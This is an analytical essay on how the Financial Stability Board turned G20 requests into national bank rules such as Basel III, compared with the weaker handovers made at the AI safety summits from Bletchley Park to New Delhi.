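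Russia was in the opposite position. Its authorities had agreed by 2025 to stay away from FSB meetings for the time being, but its finance minister came to Asheville, his first such appearance since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The G20 and the FSB started with nearly the same member governments, but they can now have disputes with different ones.

The leaders' summit near Miami in December has little on its agenda for the FSB. In November the State Department named economic growth and security as the topics (1news.az, *U.S. State Department names topics of G20 leaders' summit in Miami*, 2026). Trump assigned his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to draft the programme, and Bessent wanted a "concentrated group" after the G20 had grown into "basically the G100" (TRT World, *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit*). Since deregulation heads the year's agenda, the leaders will probably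 discuss financial rules mainly as something to reduce.

The United States did not invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank, who regularly attend, to the G20 summit. *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026), a Reuters report of 4 December, attributes this to the effort to streamline the agenda, though Secretary of State Marco Rubio still expected 34 countries. Both institutions have seats in the FSB's Plenary, so the summit will be without two of the organisations that help write the material the G20 receives.

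Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and, according to the same report, privately plans to invite both heads to its summit in Manchester in November. An official expected its priorities to include debt and international finance. Britain will probably be a more attentive host to the FSB, because the governor of the Bank of England chairs the board until mid-2028.

The FSB can keep working without the leaders' attention because its members, money and mandate don't expire with each presidency, but it depends on governments to apply what it produces. In October 2025 Bailey told the ministers of rising concern that the drive to carry out reforms was weakening, and called the G20's continued support "crucial". If political support declines further, the FSB will probably keep publishing good reports that fewer governments act on.

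### Democratic control

One objection to the arrangement is that it lets technocrats escape democratic control. Voters can't remove the central bank governors and heads of banking supervision who fill much of the Plenary. The chair, in that role, owes his duty "entirely to the FSB and the FSB membership". No parliament has a seat, approves the budget or has a right under the charter to question anyone. By the time a parliament sees a new rule, its own government has usually promised other governments to apply it, and legislators who want changes will hear that it is too late to reopen the deal.

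Defenders of the FSB rightly point out that nothing the Plenary adopts is legally binding, and that parliament can still refuse a reform that needs a new statute. Finance ministries can also block a proposal before it reaches parliament. Since 2012, the charter has called for structured public consultation on policy proposals, and the FSB revised its 2026 report on AI in finance after such a consultation.

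The record partly supports this answer. Bailey reported that the main international bank rules were still not fully in force after 15 years, so technocrats cannot simply impose their rules. Regulators, not parliaments, caused some of the delay, but it still shows that promises made in the Plenary don't settle what happens at home.

The objection is stronger on the agenda. A parliament can reject a rule, but it cannot make the FSB take up a problem the FSB has ignored. The G20 presidency can, as South Africa did, but the rest of the programme comes largely from the members. The G20's review is also less independent than it looks, because the ministries that receive the reports helped write them. Quarles promised a "balanced and independent" review of the FSB's monitoring, but he once chaired the FSB and his group consists of Plenary members. A report from outside auditors, or regular hearings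 before national parliaments, would be a better test.

### Countries without a seat

The FSB has admitted no new country since 2009, and South Africa is still its only African member. The African Union has a seat in the G20, so it can receive the FSB's reports, but it has no seat on the Plenary, which adopts them.

The FSB's rules also affect countries outside it. One of its standing committees is responsible for encouraging "global adherence" to financial standards, and many financial products cross borders whether or not the local regulator had a say. One current example is stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep their value fixed, usually at one dollar. In mid-2026 they were worth about $300 billion, 99 percent of it tied to the dollar. According to the FSB's October note, an issuer doesn't know who holds its coins, or in which country people will ask for their money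 back. A small country whose residents save in dollar stablecoins therefore relies on regulators elsewhere. If it has no seat on the FSB, it also had no vote on the recommendations those regulators are supposed to follow.

The FSB involves non-members mainly through six regional consultative groups, for the Americas, Asia, the Commonwealth of Independent States, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and Sub-Saharan Africa. The 2009 charter mentioned only "regional outreach activities", but the 2012 charter gave the groups their own article. The groups bring members together with authorities from about 70 other jurisdictions, and non-members host some of the meetings. The FSB's *Crypto Assets* page notes that the central banks of Armenia and Zambia each hosted one in 2025. Non-members can also join working groups, and the chair may invite them to the Plenary.

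In these groups, non-members can warn the FSB about risks and comment on its plans, but they can't stop a decision. The groups are also meant to promote the FSB's policies in their regions, so they spread its rules at least as much as they relay objections. Even with the 70 non-members in these groups, the FSB reaches only about half of the world's countries, not counting EU states that the EU's institutions represent.

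The Plenary could amend the charter to give each regional group a seat, which would add only six. The serious case for keeping the Plenary small applies to admitting 70 more countries one by one. The charter ties the number of seats to the size of a country's economy and its financial markets, and a failure in a large financial centre does the most damage elsewhere. Under a consensus rule, every new member is also one more government that can block a decision, and the G20 couldn't agree on a communiqué in Asheville with far fewer participants than the FSB's 70 member institutions.

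## How non-binding bank rules became national law

Bank capital is the clearest case of a G20 request that became law in most large economies. G20 leaders asked for banks to hold more capital in 2009, and the Basel Committee agreed on a package called Basel III in 2010. National authorities then wrote it into their own rules without signing a treaty, and officials from other countries checked the result. Most of the 2010 package is now in force across the FSB's membership, but the United States has still not adopted the last part of Basel III, which the Committee finished in 2017.

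### From Pittsburgh to Seoul

In Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders promised international rules by the end of 2010 that would raise the amount and quality of bank capital. They wanted countries to apply the rules by the end of 2012, but did not specify a minimum capital ratio.

The Basel Committee published a draft that December and took comments. In July 2010 one country, widely reported to be Germany, reserved its position until it had seen the final numbers. The governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee agreed on those numbers on 12 September 2010, and the G20 leaders endorsed the agreement in Seoul two months later.

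The governors reached agreement partly by giving banks more time. Banks would start meeting the new rules in January 2013 but would not have to meet them in full until January 2019, six years after the leaders' original target. The leaders had set the goal but accepted this delay, so the regulators who set the numbers in effect set the date too.

G20 communiqués mentioned Basel III 27 times between 2009 and 2024, more than any other financial reform, according to the Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), the interim report of the review that Randal Quarles led.

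### The capital ratio, with an example

A bank's capital is mainly the money that shareholders have invested and the profits they have left in the bank. It absorbs losses first because the bank doesn't have to pay it back. The purest form is common equity, meaning ordinary shares and retained profits.

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, which regulators calculate by multiplying each asset by a risk weight and adding up the results. In the simplest version of the rules before Basel III, a loan to a company without a credit rating counted in full, a home mortgage counted at 35 percent, and a bond from a highly rated government counted at zero.

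Suppose a bank has lent $65 billion to companies and $100 billion to home buyers, and holds $35 billion of government bonds. Its assets are worth $200 billion. Its risk-weighted assets are $100 billion, made up of $65 billion for the company loans, $35 billion for the home loans and zero for the bonds.

| Requirement | Share of risk-weighted assets | Common equity the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum before Basel III | 2% | $2 billion |
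| Basel III minimum | 4.5% | $4.5 billion |
| With the conservation buffer of 2.5% | 7% | $7 billion |
| With the lowest surcharge for a globally systemic bank, 1% | 8% | $8 billion |
| With a surcharge of 2.5% | 9.5% | $9.5 billion |
| With the highest surcharge, 3.5% | 10.5% | $10.5 billion |

Before the crisis, this bank could have operated with common equity worth 1 percent of its total assets, and a fall of just over 1 percent in the value of those assets would have wiped out its shareholders. It also needed other kinds of capital to bring the total to 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, but much of that was closer to debt and did little to absorb losses while a bank was still open. The change was larger than the table shows, because Basel III also tightened the definition of common equity. Banks must now deduct items such as goodwill, which is worth little when a bank is in trouble.

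Unlike the minimum, the conservation buffer can be partly used up in a bad year, but the bank must then limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer. Suppose the example bank holds $7 billion in capital and loses $1 billion. If its risk-weighted assets stay the same, its ratio falls to 6 percent, and at that level it must keep at least 60 percent of its earnings. In 2008 some banks kept paying dividends while they were running out of capital.

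National authorities can add a further buffer of up to 2.5 percent during a lending boom and release it in a slump. The Committee introduced this buffer in response to the leaders' request in Washington for ways to make finance less procyclical.

The surcharge applies only to banks whose failure would damage the world's financial system. The Basel Committee scores banks on their size, complexity, links to other firms, business across borders and how hard they would be to replace. The FSB and the Committee have used these scores since 2011 to identify 29 or 30 banks each year. A higher score means a higher surcharge. The Committee left the top step of 3.5 percent empty at first, to discourage the largest banks from growing into it.

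These banks must also meet an FSB standard called total loss-absorbing capacity, which requires them to hold capital and long-term debt that authorities can write off or turn into shares when a bank fails, so that investors pay for the rescue. Since 2022 the minimum has generally been 18 percent of risk-weighted assets, or $18 billion for the example bank.

### From the Basel text to national rules

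In the United States, bank regulators adopted Basel III without a vote in Congress. A 1983 law had already given them the power to set minimum capital, and in July 2013 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies issued the new ratios as regulations. The largest banks had to start applying them in January 2014.

The European Union needed legislation, so its governments and the European Parliament passed a regulation and a directive in 2013, which took effect in January 2014. The EU applied the rules to all its banks, although the Basel Committee writes its standards for banks that operate internationally. The legislators also changed the rules, exempting many derivatives contracts with companies, pension funds and governments from a new capital charge because they worried that banks would pass the cost on to these customers.

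The Basel Committee had set up a programme in 2012 to catch such differences. Under it, the Committee tracks whether each member has adopted each standard on time. A team of experts from other members also compares the domestic rules with the Basel text line by line and grades them, and the Committee publishes the report. In December 2014 the United States received "largely compliant", the second-best of four grades. The EU received "materially non-compliant", the second-worst, partly because of the derivatives exemption.

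### Why governments complied without a treaty

The most important reason is probably that the officials who agree to Basel standards are largely the same ones who apply them at home. An American regulator who accepted the 7 percent did not have to persuade a legislature to approve it later. These officials also wanted banks to hold more capital because they would have to deal with the next failure.

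Published peer reviews made it embarrassing for countries to leave gaps in their rules. China and Switzerland changed some of their rules while the Basel Committee was still assessing them, and both received good grades. The EU kept its derivatives exemption despite a bad grade. Reviewers seem able to get technical mistakes corrected, but they have much less influence over a parliament's deliberate choices. The FSB's own peer reviews each cover a single country or a single topic.

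The IMF added an outside check in September 2010, when it made its assessments of financial systems compulsory every five years for 25 jurisdictions with large or closely connected financial sectors. The United States, long the most prominent country without an assessment, completed its first that year. The IMF can't force a country that doesn't borrow from it to change a rule, but its staff can question officials at length and publish what they find.

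Investors also put pressure on the banks. Once there was a common definition of capital, they could compare a French bank with a Japanese one, and a bank that seemed to be waiting until 2019 to meet the full ratios looked weak. Most large banks met them years early.

As Geithner described in Pittsburgh, competition between countries gives governments an interest in holding each other to a standard. But if a large country holds back from adopting the rules, others have a reason to wait too, because they fear losing business to its banks. This happened in the disputes over the last part of Basel III.

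### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 interim review relied on reports that the FSB and other bodies had already published and did not examine why countries had fallen behind. It described compliance with the 2010 capital rules as strong, although many countries had adopted them long after the deadlines. Countries had generally done better on the reforms they agreed soon after the crisis than on later ones.

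Derivatives are a good example of the early reforms. In 2009 the leaders wanted banks to report privately traded derivatives to central databases and, by the end of 2012, to settle standardised contracts through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller. The countries with the vast majority of this trading now have such rules. Progress among the rest has nearly stopped, and no other FSB member adopted comprehensive reporting requirements in five years. The FSB made new proposals on money market funds in 2021, after the panic of March 2020, but only seven jurisdictions had introduced or adjusted the relevant tools by early 2024.

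One explanation is that fear of another crisis fades. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that lasting international rules usually follow a disaster, and credits the crisis of 2007–08 with producing both the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and Basel III. The record fits that argument, but countries have also had less time to adopt the later reforms, many of which concern investment funds and crypto-assets, where national laws differ more than they do for banks. The FSB also suggests that the pandemic distracted regulators.

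Many of the smaller reforms are recorded as complete based only on members' own reports, often from 2022. The FSB has methods for assessing whether a country meets the FSB's standard for dealing with failing banks, but nobody has used them to carry out a full assessment.

The FSB published the final report on 14 October 2026. According to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Reuters reporting, Quarles's group put most of the blame on national differences in law, market structure and policymaking capacity. The group also faulted the FSB for not always considering these differences when it wrote its recommendations, and for making some recommendations needlessly hard to apply.

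This explanation is plausible for a small country with few regulators, but less so for the United States, which has ample expertise and helped write Basel III.

### The last Basel III rules

The Basel Committee finished the package in 2017, mainly because it no longer trusted some of the numbers banks reported. Regulators had let large banks calculate risk weights with their own models, and banks with similar loans got very different results. The Committee restricted the models and added an "output floor", which stops a bank from reporting risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard formula gives.

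The standard formula gives $100 billion for the example bank. If the bank's own models gave $60 billion, it could meet the 7 percent requirement with $4.2 billion of common equity. The floor requires it to count at least $72.5 billion, so it needs about $5.1 billion.

These rules were due in January 2023. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) reported that most of its members had final rules on credit risk and the floor by September 2025, but that count understates the gap because the United States and the United Kingdom were not among them. Britain had confirmed that it would start at the beginning of 2027. The EU had applied most of the package since January 2025, but in June 2025 it postponed the rules for trading risks a second time, until January 2027. European officials and the Bank of England both cited the uncertainty in Washington as a reason for their delays, because they did not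 want their banks to compete under stricter rules than American banks.

American regulators have produced three different versions of what is meant to be a single standard. According to official estimates reported in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), the July 2023 plan would have raised the common equity that affected banks must hold by 16 percent overall, and a softer 2024 version would have raised it by 9 percent for the globally systemic banks. On 19 March 2026, the agencies replaced these with proposals that would lower the requirement. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, a law firm's summary, puts the estimated cut at up to 4.8 percent for the largest banks, 5.2 percent for large regional banks and 7.8 percent for smaller ones.

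These are percentages of the existing requirement, so the changes are smaller than they may sound. If the example bank needs $9.5 billion today, a 4.8 percent cut would lower that by about $460 million, while a 16 percent increase would have added about $1.5 billion. Roland (2026), in *US Fed's Bowman says Basel III, G-SIB proposals will decrease bank capital*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described the combined reduction for large banks as "a small amount".

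Basel III sets minimum requirements, so a country whose rules are stricter, as American rules were in places, can loosen them and still comply. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, a March 2026 speech, Bowman presented the changes as removing overlaps and matching requirements to actual risk. Critics of the 2023 plan had complained that it went beyond what the Basel Committee asked for. The G20 wanted the international minimum in order to raise capital, but it also gave American banks an argument for lower requirements.

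The banks lobbied hard and were still asking for changes in December 2026. One dispute concerns credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. American banks hold no capital against them. The proposal would count 10 percent of the unused amount, the same figure as in the Basel text. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports the banks' warning that they might offer less credit, and the regulators' reply that a bank might not cancel its customers' credit lines in a crisis.

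The advocacy group Better Markets has sued, accusing Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to shape the rules. In November the Federal Reserve asked the judge to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). On 1 December Bowman told a committee of the House of Representatives that the agencies would finish soon. Portfolio reports that she expected final rules before the end of the year, while EconoTimes says she gave no specific date. Final rules issued in December would still come nine years after the Basel Committee's agreement and seventeen years after the leaders' request in Pittsburgh.

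### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next morning. Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. On 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, one of the globally systemic banks.

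Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital ratio was well above the minimum. In 2019, the United States had exempted banks of its size from parts of the Basel III package, including the full rule on liquidity buffers. The Federal Reserve later estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9 percent short of that rule's requirement in December 2022, three months before it failed. The exemption didn't clearly break any promise, since the Basel standards are for internationally active banks, but the case supports the EU's decision to apply them more widely.

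Silicon Valley Bank had also been allowed to leave losses on some of its bonds out of its capital ratio. The American proposals of 2026 would end that option for large regional banks over five years, according to Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief*. The change mainly covers bonds that a bank might sell. Most of the bank's losses were on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, so the new rule would have revealed only a small part of the problem.

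Credit Suisse is harder for supporters of the reforms to explain. It was subject to the full set of rules, including the surcharge, and it met its capital requirements until the end. Customers left because they had lost confidence in its management after years of scandals and losses. The Swiss government then used emergency powers and public guarantees to support a merger, although the reforms were supposed to let such a bank fail without public money.

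The loss-absorbing capital still helped. The authorities wrote off about 16 billion francs of the bank's bonds, and depositors lost nothing. The FSB concluded that its standard for failing banks was sound but countries needed to prepare better, above all by arranging emergency funding in advance. IMF and World Bank assessments had found gaps in this funding as early as 2018, but the FSB acknowledged in 2025 that it had never monitored the issue comprehensively. It did so in an October 2026 peer review, which found that fewer than half of the jurisdictions had funding that was clearly defined, large enough and quick to use, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*.

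### How much the FSB has achieved

Eric Helleiner doubted in 2010 that the FSB could do all that its founders hoped. In his book *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), he argued more broadly that the crisis had changed global financial governance much less than people assumed. American officials had presented the FSB as a fourth pillar of the world economy, next to the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. Helleiner thought this greatly exaggerated its importance, because national authorities still decided whether and how to apply its standards.

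Events since then support his view that the FSB lacks power. It could not stop the United States from rewriting its plans twice, or stop Britain and the EU from waiting for the United States. The Financial Stability Board (2025) conceded that incomplete reforms left the financial system vulnerable to shocks.

The case for the reforms is that they made banks stronger. By the Basel Committee's own monitoring, the average common equity ratio of large international banks rose from about 7 percent in 2011 to about 13 percent in the early 2020s. An FSB evaluation in 2021 found that the reforms for systemic banks had made them more resilient and easier to wind down, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. According to the 2025 review, the parts of Basel III already in force helped prevent a worse crisis in 2023.

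Two of these judgements come from the FSB, which has an interest in the answer. The capital figures are stronger evidence because they come from the banks' accounts, which auditors and investors also examine. They don't prove that the banks would survive another crisis like 2008. The pandemic was a poor test of the banks because governments gave so much support to households and companies, and the events of 2023 were much smaller than the 2008 crisis.

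It is also hard to say how much of the extra capital is due to the international agreement. Switzerland and the United States set some requirements above the Basel minimum, and most governments would have demanded some increase after the crisis anyway. But the recent delays suggest that without a common standard and timetable, each government would have had a reason to wait for the others, and some would probably have accepted lower requirements.

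Helleiner and the defenders of the reforms can therefore both be largely right, because he was describing the FSB's authority and they are describing the banks. Basel III is also a generous test of the FSB, because the Basel Committee wrote it and checks whether members adopt it. The FSB's own main standard, on dealing with failing financial firms, has had mixed results. Every member that is home to a globally systemic bank has adopted the requirement for loss-absorbing capacity. But many members outside the EU, Britain and the United States still lack the full set of legal powers to deal with a failing bank or insurer, and some have told the FSB that they don't plan to introduce the missing powers.

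The 2026 report recommends that the FSB normally begin with broad principles when a new risk appears and add detailed requirements only as it understands the risk better, according to Portfolio. This is closer to the modest role that Helleiner expected in 2010. Starting with principles should make agreement easier, but it will make compliance harder to judge. The 2025 review had already warned that the FSB's recommendations on borrowing by investment funds and other non-banks leave countries so much discretion that reviewers will struggle to tell whether anyone has carried them out.

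## What the AI summits handed on, and to whom

Governments signed many texts at the AI summits but seldom gave a named body a specific task and a deadline. Their clearest assignment was a scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report, which is allowed to describe the risks of AI but not to recommend responses to them. Participants at Bletchley Park also agreed that the world needed common safety standards, but they left that work to later summits, which did not assign it to anyone.

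### Bletchley Park, November 2023

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write national policies, which could differ.

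They relied on "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" for joint action. They used that phrase four times, and the only forum they named with it was their own series of summits. Parts of the G20's Washington plan were just as vague, but in other parts the leaders gave named bodies a task and a deadline.

On the second day a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met the heads of the leading AI companies to discuss testing. In *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement published by the UK government, these governments said they planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing advanced models and to develop shared standards "in due course". Britain announced its own AI Safety Institute and wanted it ready in time to test the next generation of models. Britain had therefore given a named body a task and a rough deadline, but the body was its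 own agency, and the other governments only welcomed it.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a firmer commitment than the statement itself. It says countries and companies agreed to "state-led testing" of the next models before release. In the statement, governments accepted only an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders test models, and nobody promised to hold back an untested model. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from that April that three of the four developers that had agreed to give the British institute early access had not yet done so. This evidence is second-hand and covers only the first six months, but it shows how little the institute could do if a company delayed.

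The chair's summary also lists ideas that the participants put off. Some wanted to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law. Others suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, or should start testing it during training. The hosts recorded agreement on one point, that common international safety standards were needed and that compliance should be scientifically measurable. The G20 leaders had usually given such work to a technical body and asked for a draft by their next meeting, whereas the participants at Bletchley Park agreed to discuss the matter again in South Korea and France.

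### Seoul, May 2024

The same ten countries and the EU held the leaders' session in Seoul. Their *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) lists the organisations they wanted to work with but gives none of them a task. The organisations are the United Nations, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative of governments that the OECD now hosts.

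The leaders came closer to a handover in an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). There they announced a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety, whose members might exchange tests, share information about models and keep track of incidents. The leaders said they intended to "report progress" but did not say to whom or when, and they set no date for the network to start.

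The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which addressed the harder question of when a model becomes too dangerous. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they wanted shared risk thresholds and a common understanding of which capabilities could pose severe risks, such as helping someone acquire a biological weapon or evading human oversight. They aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit in early 2025. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign this statement.

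This was the governments' closest equivalent to the tasks the G20 set in 2009. It had a subject and a date, and the signatories could have written the result into their own laws. But they gave the job to themselves, so no committee or chair was responsible for producing a draft or explaining a delay. The Paris statement contained no thresholds.

Companies made the most specific promises in Seoul. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, explaining how it measures severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the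 risks below that level. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), listed more signatories by February 2025, and about a dozen companies published frameworks that year.

In their declaration, the leaders "welcome" the plan for a network but only "note" the companies' commitments, which is about the weakest acknowledgement in diplomatic language. They didn't ask any public body to check whether the frameworks were good enough, so each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

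The G20 had also begun by leaving hedge funds to the industry's own best practices, but within five months it called for compulsory registration. The AI summits have not made a similar call for compulsory rules. The commitments still influenced public rules, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on them.

### Paris and New Delhi

The thresholds and the companies' frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, but the statement the hosts had prepared was about other matters. RUSI found that a leaked draft was vague, made no firm commitments and barely mentioned the aims of the Bletchley Park summit. RUSI also cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental effects and the United Nations.

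The signatories of the final text wanted AI to be open, inclusive and sustainable, and AI markets to be competitive. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists China, the Vatican and the African Union Commission among them. Business Standard reported that Britain and the United States refused to sign. Britain had started the summit series and the United States had most of the leading AI companies, so the work begun in Seoul lost much of its support.

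The Paris signatories repeated a promise to set up two bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But governments had made that promise at the United Nations in September 2024, and the UN was to write the mandates.

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published as the New Delhi summit opened, predicted that the meeting would not produce a meaningful agreement on governance because it was too crowded and had too many agendas. The declaration supports that prediction, since the signatories mostly "took note" of voluntary initiatives in areas such as skills, science and access to AI. The main safety initiative was a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can use. It could help a government that has no testers of its own, but nobody has to contribute to it, and the signatories set no deadline for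 adding any particular content.

### The assignments and the five tests

None of the summit texts uses the five tests of a designated successor, so the answers in the table are judgements. "Partly" in the last column means some governments could act on the result, but the body could not compel them to.

| Assignment | Named body | Written task | Deadline | Reports back | Members can apply the result at home |
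|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate on frontier risks (Bletchley Park) | No | Broad | No | No | No members |
| Test new models (Bletchley Park) | Only the British institute | Yes | Next generation of models | No | Partly |
| Review the science (Bletchley Park) | Yes, a chair and secretariat | Yes | Next summit | Yes | No |
| Build a network for safety science (Seoul) | Not yet in existence | Broad | No | Intended, to nobody in particular | Partly |
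| Propose risk thresholds (Seoul) | No, the ministers themselves | Yes | Paris summit | Not specified | Yes |
| Publish safety frameworks (Seoul) | Yes, the companies | Yes | Paris summit | To the public | Only in their own firms |
| Set up a UN panel and Dialogue (Paris) | Yes | Left to the UN | No | To the UN | No |
| Share safety tools (New Delhi) | A voluntary platform | Broad | No | No | Partly |

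The scientific review passes every test except the last. The thresholds show nearly the reverse, since governments could have applied them but named no body to work them out. If the ministers in Seoul had given the thresholds to a standing group of their own officials, with the same deadline and a duty to publish a draft, that group would have been a successor like the G20's, at least for one subject.

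The companies also did well on most of the tests, and some of them did what they had agreed to do. But a company that writes its own framework can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, whereas a bank supervisor writes rules for banks and can stop a bank from paying dividends.

### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support the "State of the Science" report, which Britain commissioned as the summit's host. The UK government's one-page statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), sets out the terms. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to lead the work and promised to provide the secretariat. A group of academics would write the text, advised by a panel of experts representing the participating countries.

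The authors' task was narrow. They had to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI and point out where more research was needed, without producing new findings or making policy or regulatory recommendations. They also had to publish before the next summit.

Bengio's group kept to the timetable, publishing an interim report in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that ministers in Seoul asked for the next report in time for Paris. The group presented a full report in Paris in February 2025 and a second in New Delhi a year later. This assignment is the only one from Bletchley Park that has clearly survived three changes of host and a change of theme.

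The UK government says that neither industry nor any government influenced the content of the 2025 edition, although companies and civil society groups sent comments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has contributors from the Alan Turing Institute in London, the University of California, the AI model tester Apollo Research, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, still provides staff for the report's secretariat.

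Governments have much less influence over Bengio's report than over the FSB's reports, which finance ministries help shape before they receive them. This independence makes Bengio's report more credible as science, but it also makes it easier for a government to praise the report without acting on it.

Assessing a risk is also a different job from writing a rule about it. Suppose researchers find in small studies that a new model helps biology students plan a dangerous experiment, probably more than a web search would. The report can describe the studies and set out how far experts disagree. A rule requires somebody to decide how much help is too much, who runs the test, whether the developer must wait for the result, and how many harmless models it is worth delaying to stop a harmful one. Better evidence makes these decisions easier, but somebody with authority still has to make them.

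Bank capital requirements were set the same way. Economists could estimate how much safer banks become when they hold more capital and how much more expensive loans become, but no study established that the governors should choose 7 percent in 2010. They weighed the added safety against the more expensive loans, then applied their decision in their own countries.

Wide support for the report probably also depended on the ban on recommendations. Governments can agree more easily that somebody should study a danger than on who may inspect a company's models. The statement on the report lists 29 countries and the EU, including the United States and China. The statement on testing, from the same day, lists ten countries and the EU, but not China.

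The scientific report's weak point is its hosting arrangement. Britain offered to provide the secretariat as host of the first summit, and the countries' original agreement did not include a permanent arrangement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, considered who should take over and called the network of AI safety institutes "a logical successor", though it saw uncertainties about the network as an institution. It also considered the OECD, which had experience with similar work but a limited membership, and the International Science Council, which was less geopolitically contentious but had less secure funding. Carnegie was discussing who should produce the scientific report, so its remark doesn't show that anyone had chosen the institutes to write rules.

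### The Oxford Martin memo

The most detailed plan for giving the summits themselves more structure is *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a January 2025 memo from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Thirty people wrote it, including Bengio, two Google DeepMind employees and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on Bletchley Park. They know the summits well, but their praise for the first two comes from insiders.

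For the secretariat, they set out three options:

- **Light coordination.** The host does nearly everything, perhaps with help from the previous and next hosts. This is cheap and flexible, but records and experience are easily lost.
- **A hybrid.** A small core team stays on from one summit to the next, and each host adds its own people. The team could grow if the work did.
- **A formal secretariat.** An independent office has its own staff and money, probably inside an international organisation. It would provide the most continuity but would take long negotiations, and some countries might distrust the organisation that housed it. The memo gives the example of the OECD, which China has not joined.

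The authors recommend the hybrid. They would also split the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI and would bring together countries with strong AI industries, expertise or regulation. They suggest fifteen countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, with the leading companies probably as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover uses of AI in the public interest. (Diplomats normally use "Track 2" for unofficial talks between academics and former officials, as the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) does, so the memo's label can confuse.)

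A committee of Track 1 members would set that track's agenda for several years ahead, and each host would set the agenda for Track 2. Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check whether participants had kept earlier promises.

Under this plan, New Delhi could have held its exhibition for hundreds of thousands of visitors while sixteen delegations met separately to discuss risk thresholds. The plan would also have made it harder for a host to drop a subject, as France largely did with the thresholds. But it would not have produced a successor like the FSB, because the committee would choose subjects, the secretariat would keep records, and neither would write safety standards. The authors suggest regular contact with the network of institutes for technical knowledge, but warn that China might feel excluded if the summits relied on the network too heavily.

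Since then the organisers have named hosts well in advance, as the memo asked. The July 2026 update of *The Future of the AI Summit Series* finds most of the memo's other requests still unmet and again calls for the two tracks, a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings. It argues that the informal arrangements are limiting what the series can achieve in policy, and warns that growing public participation could crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.

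The 2025 memo also contains a good argument against moving too fast. According to the memo, governments joined early partly because the summits required so little institutional commitment. A host could shape the meeting around its own interests, which gave its prime minister or president a reason to put effort into it, and its negotiators could use the publicity to get promises from others. Fixed membership and procedures might have kept some countries away. The memo concedes that the early success could also be due to determined leaders in Britain and France, and two or three summits are too few to separate the explanations.

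The G20 is a partial counterexample to this argument, because its leaders kept their own meetings informal and left the formal structure to the FSB. The AI summits could likewise have stayed informal while a small committee of officials worked on thresholds.

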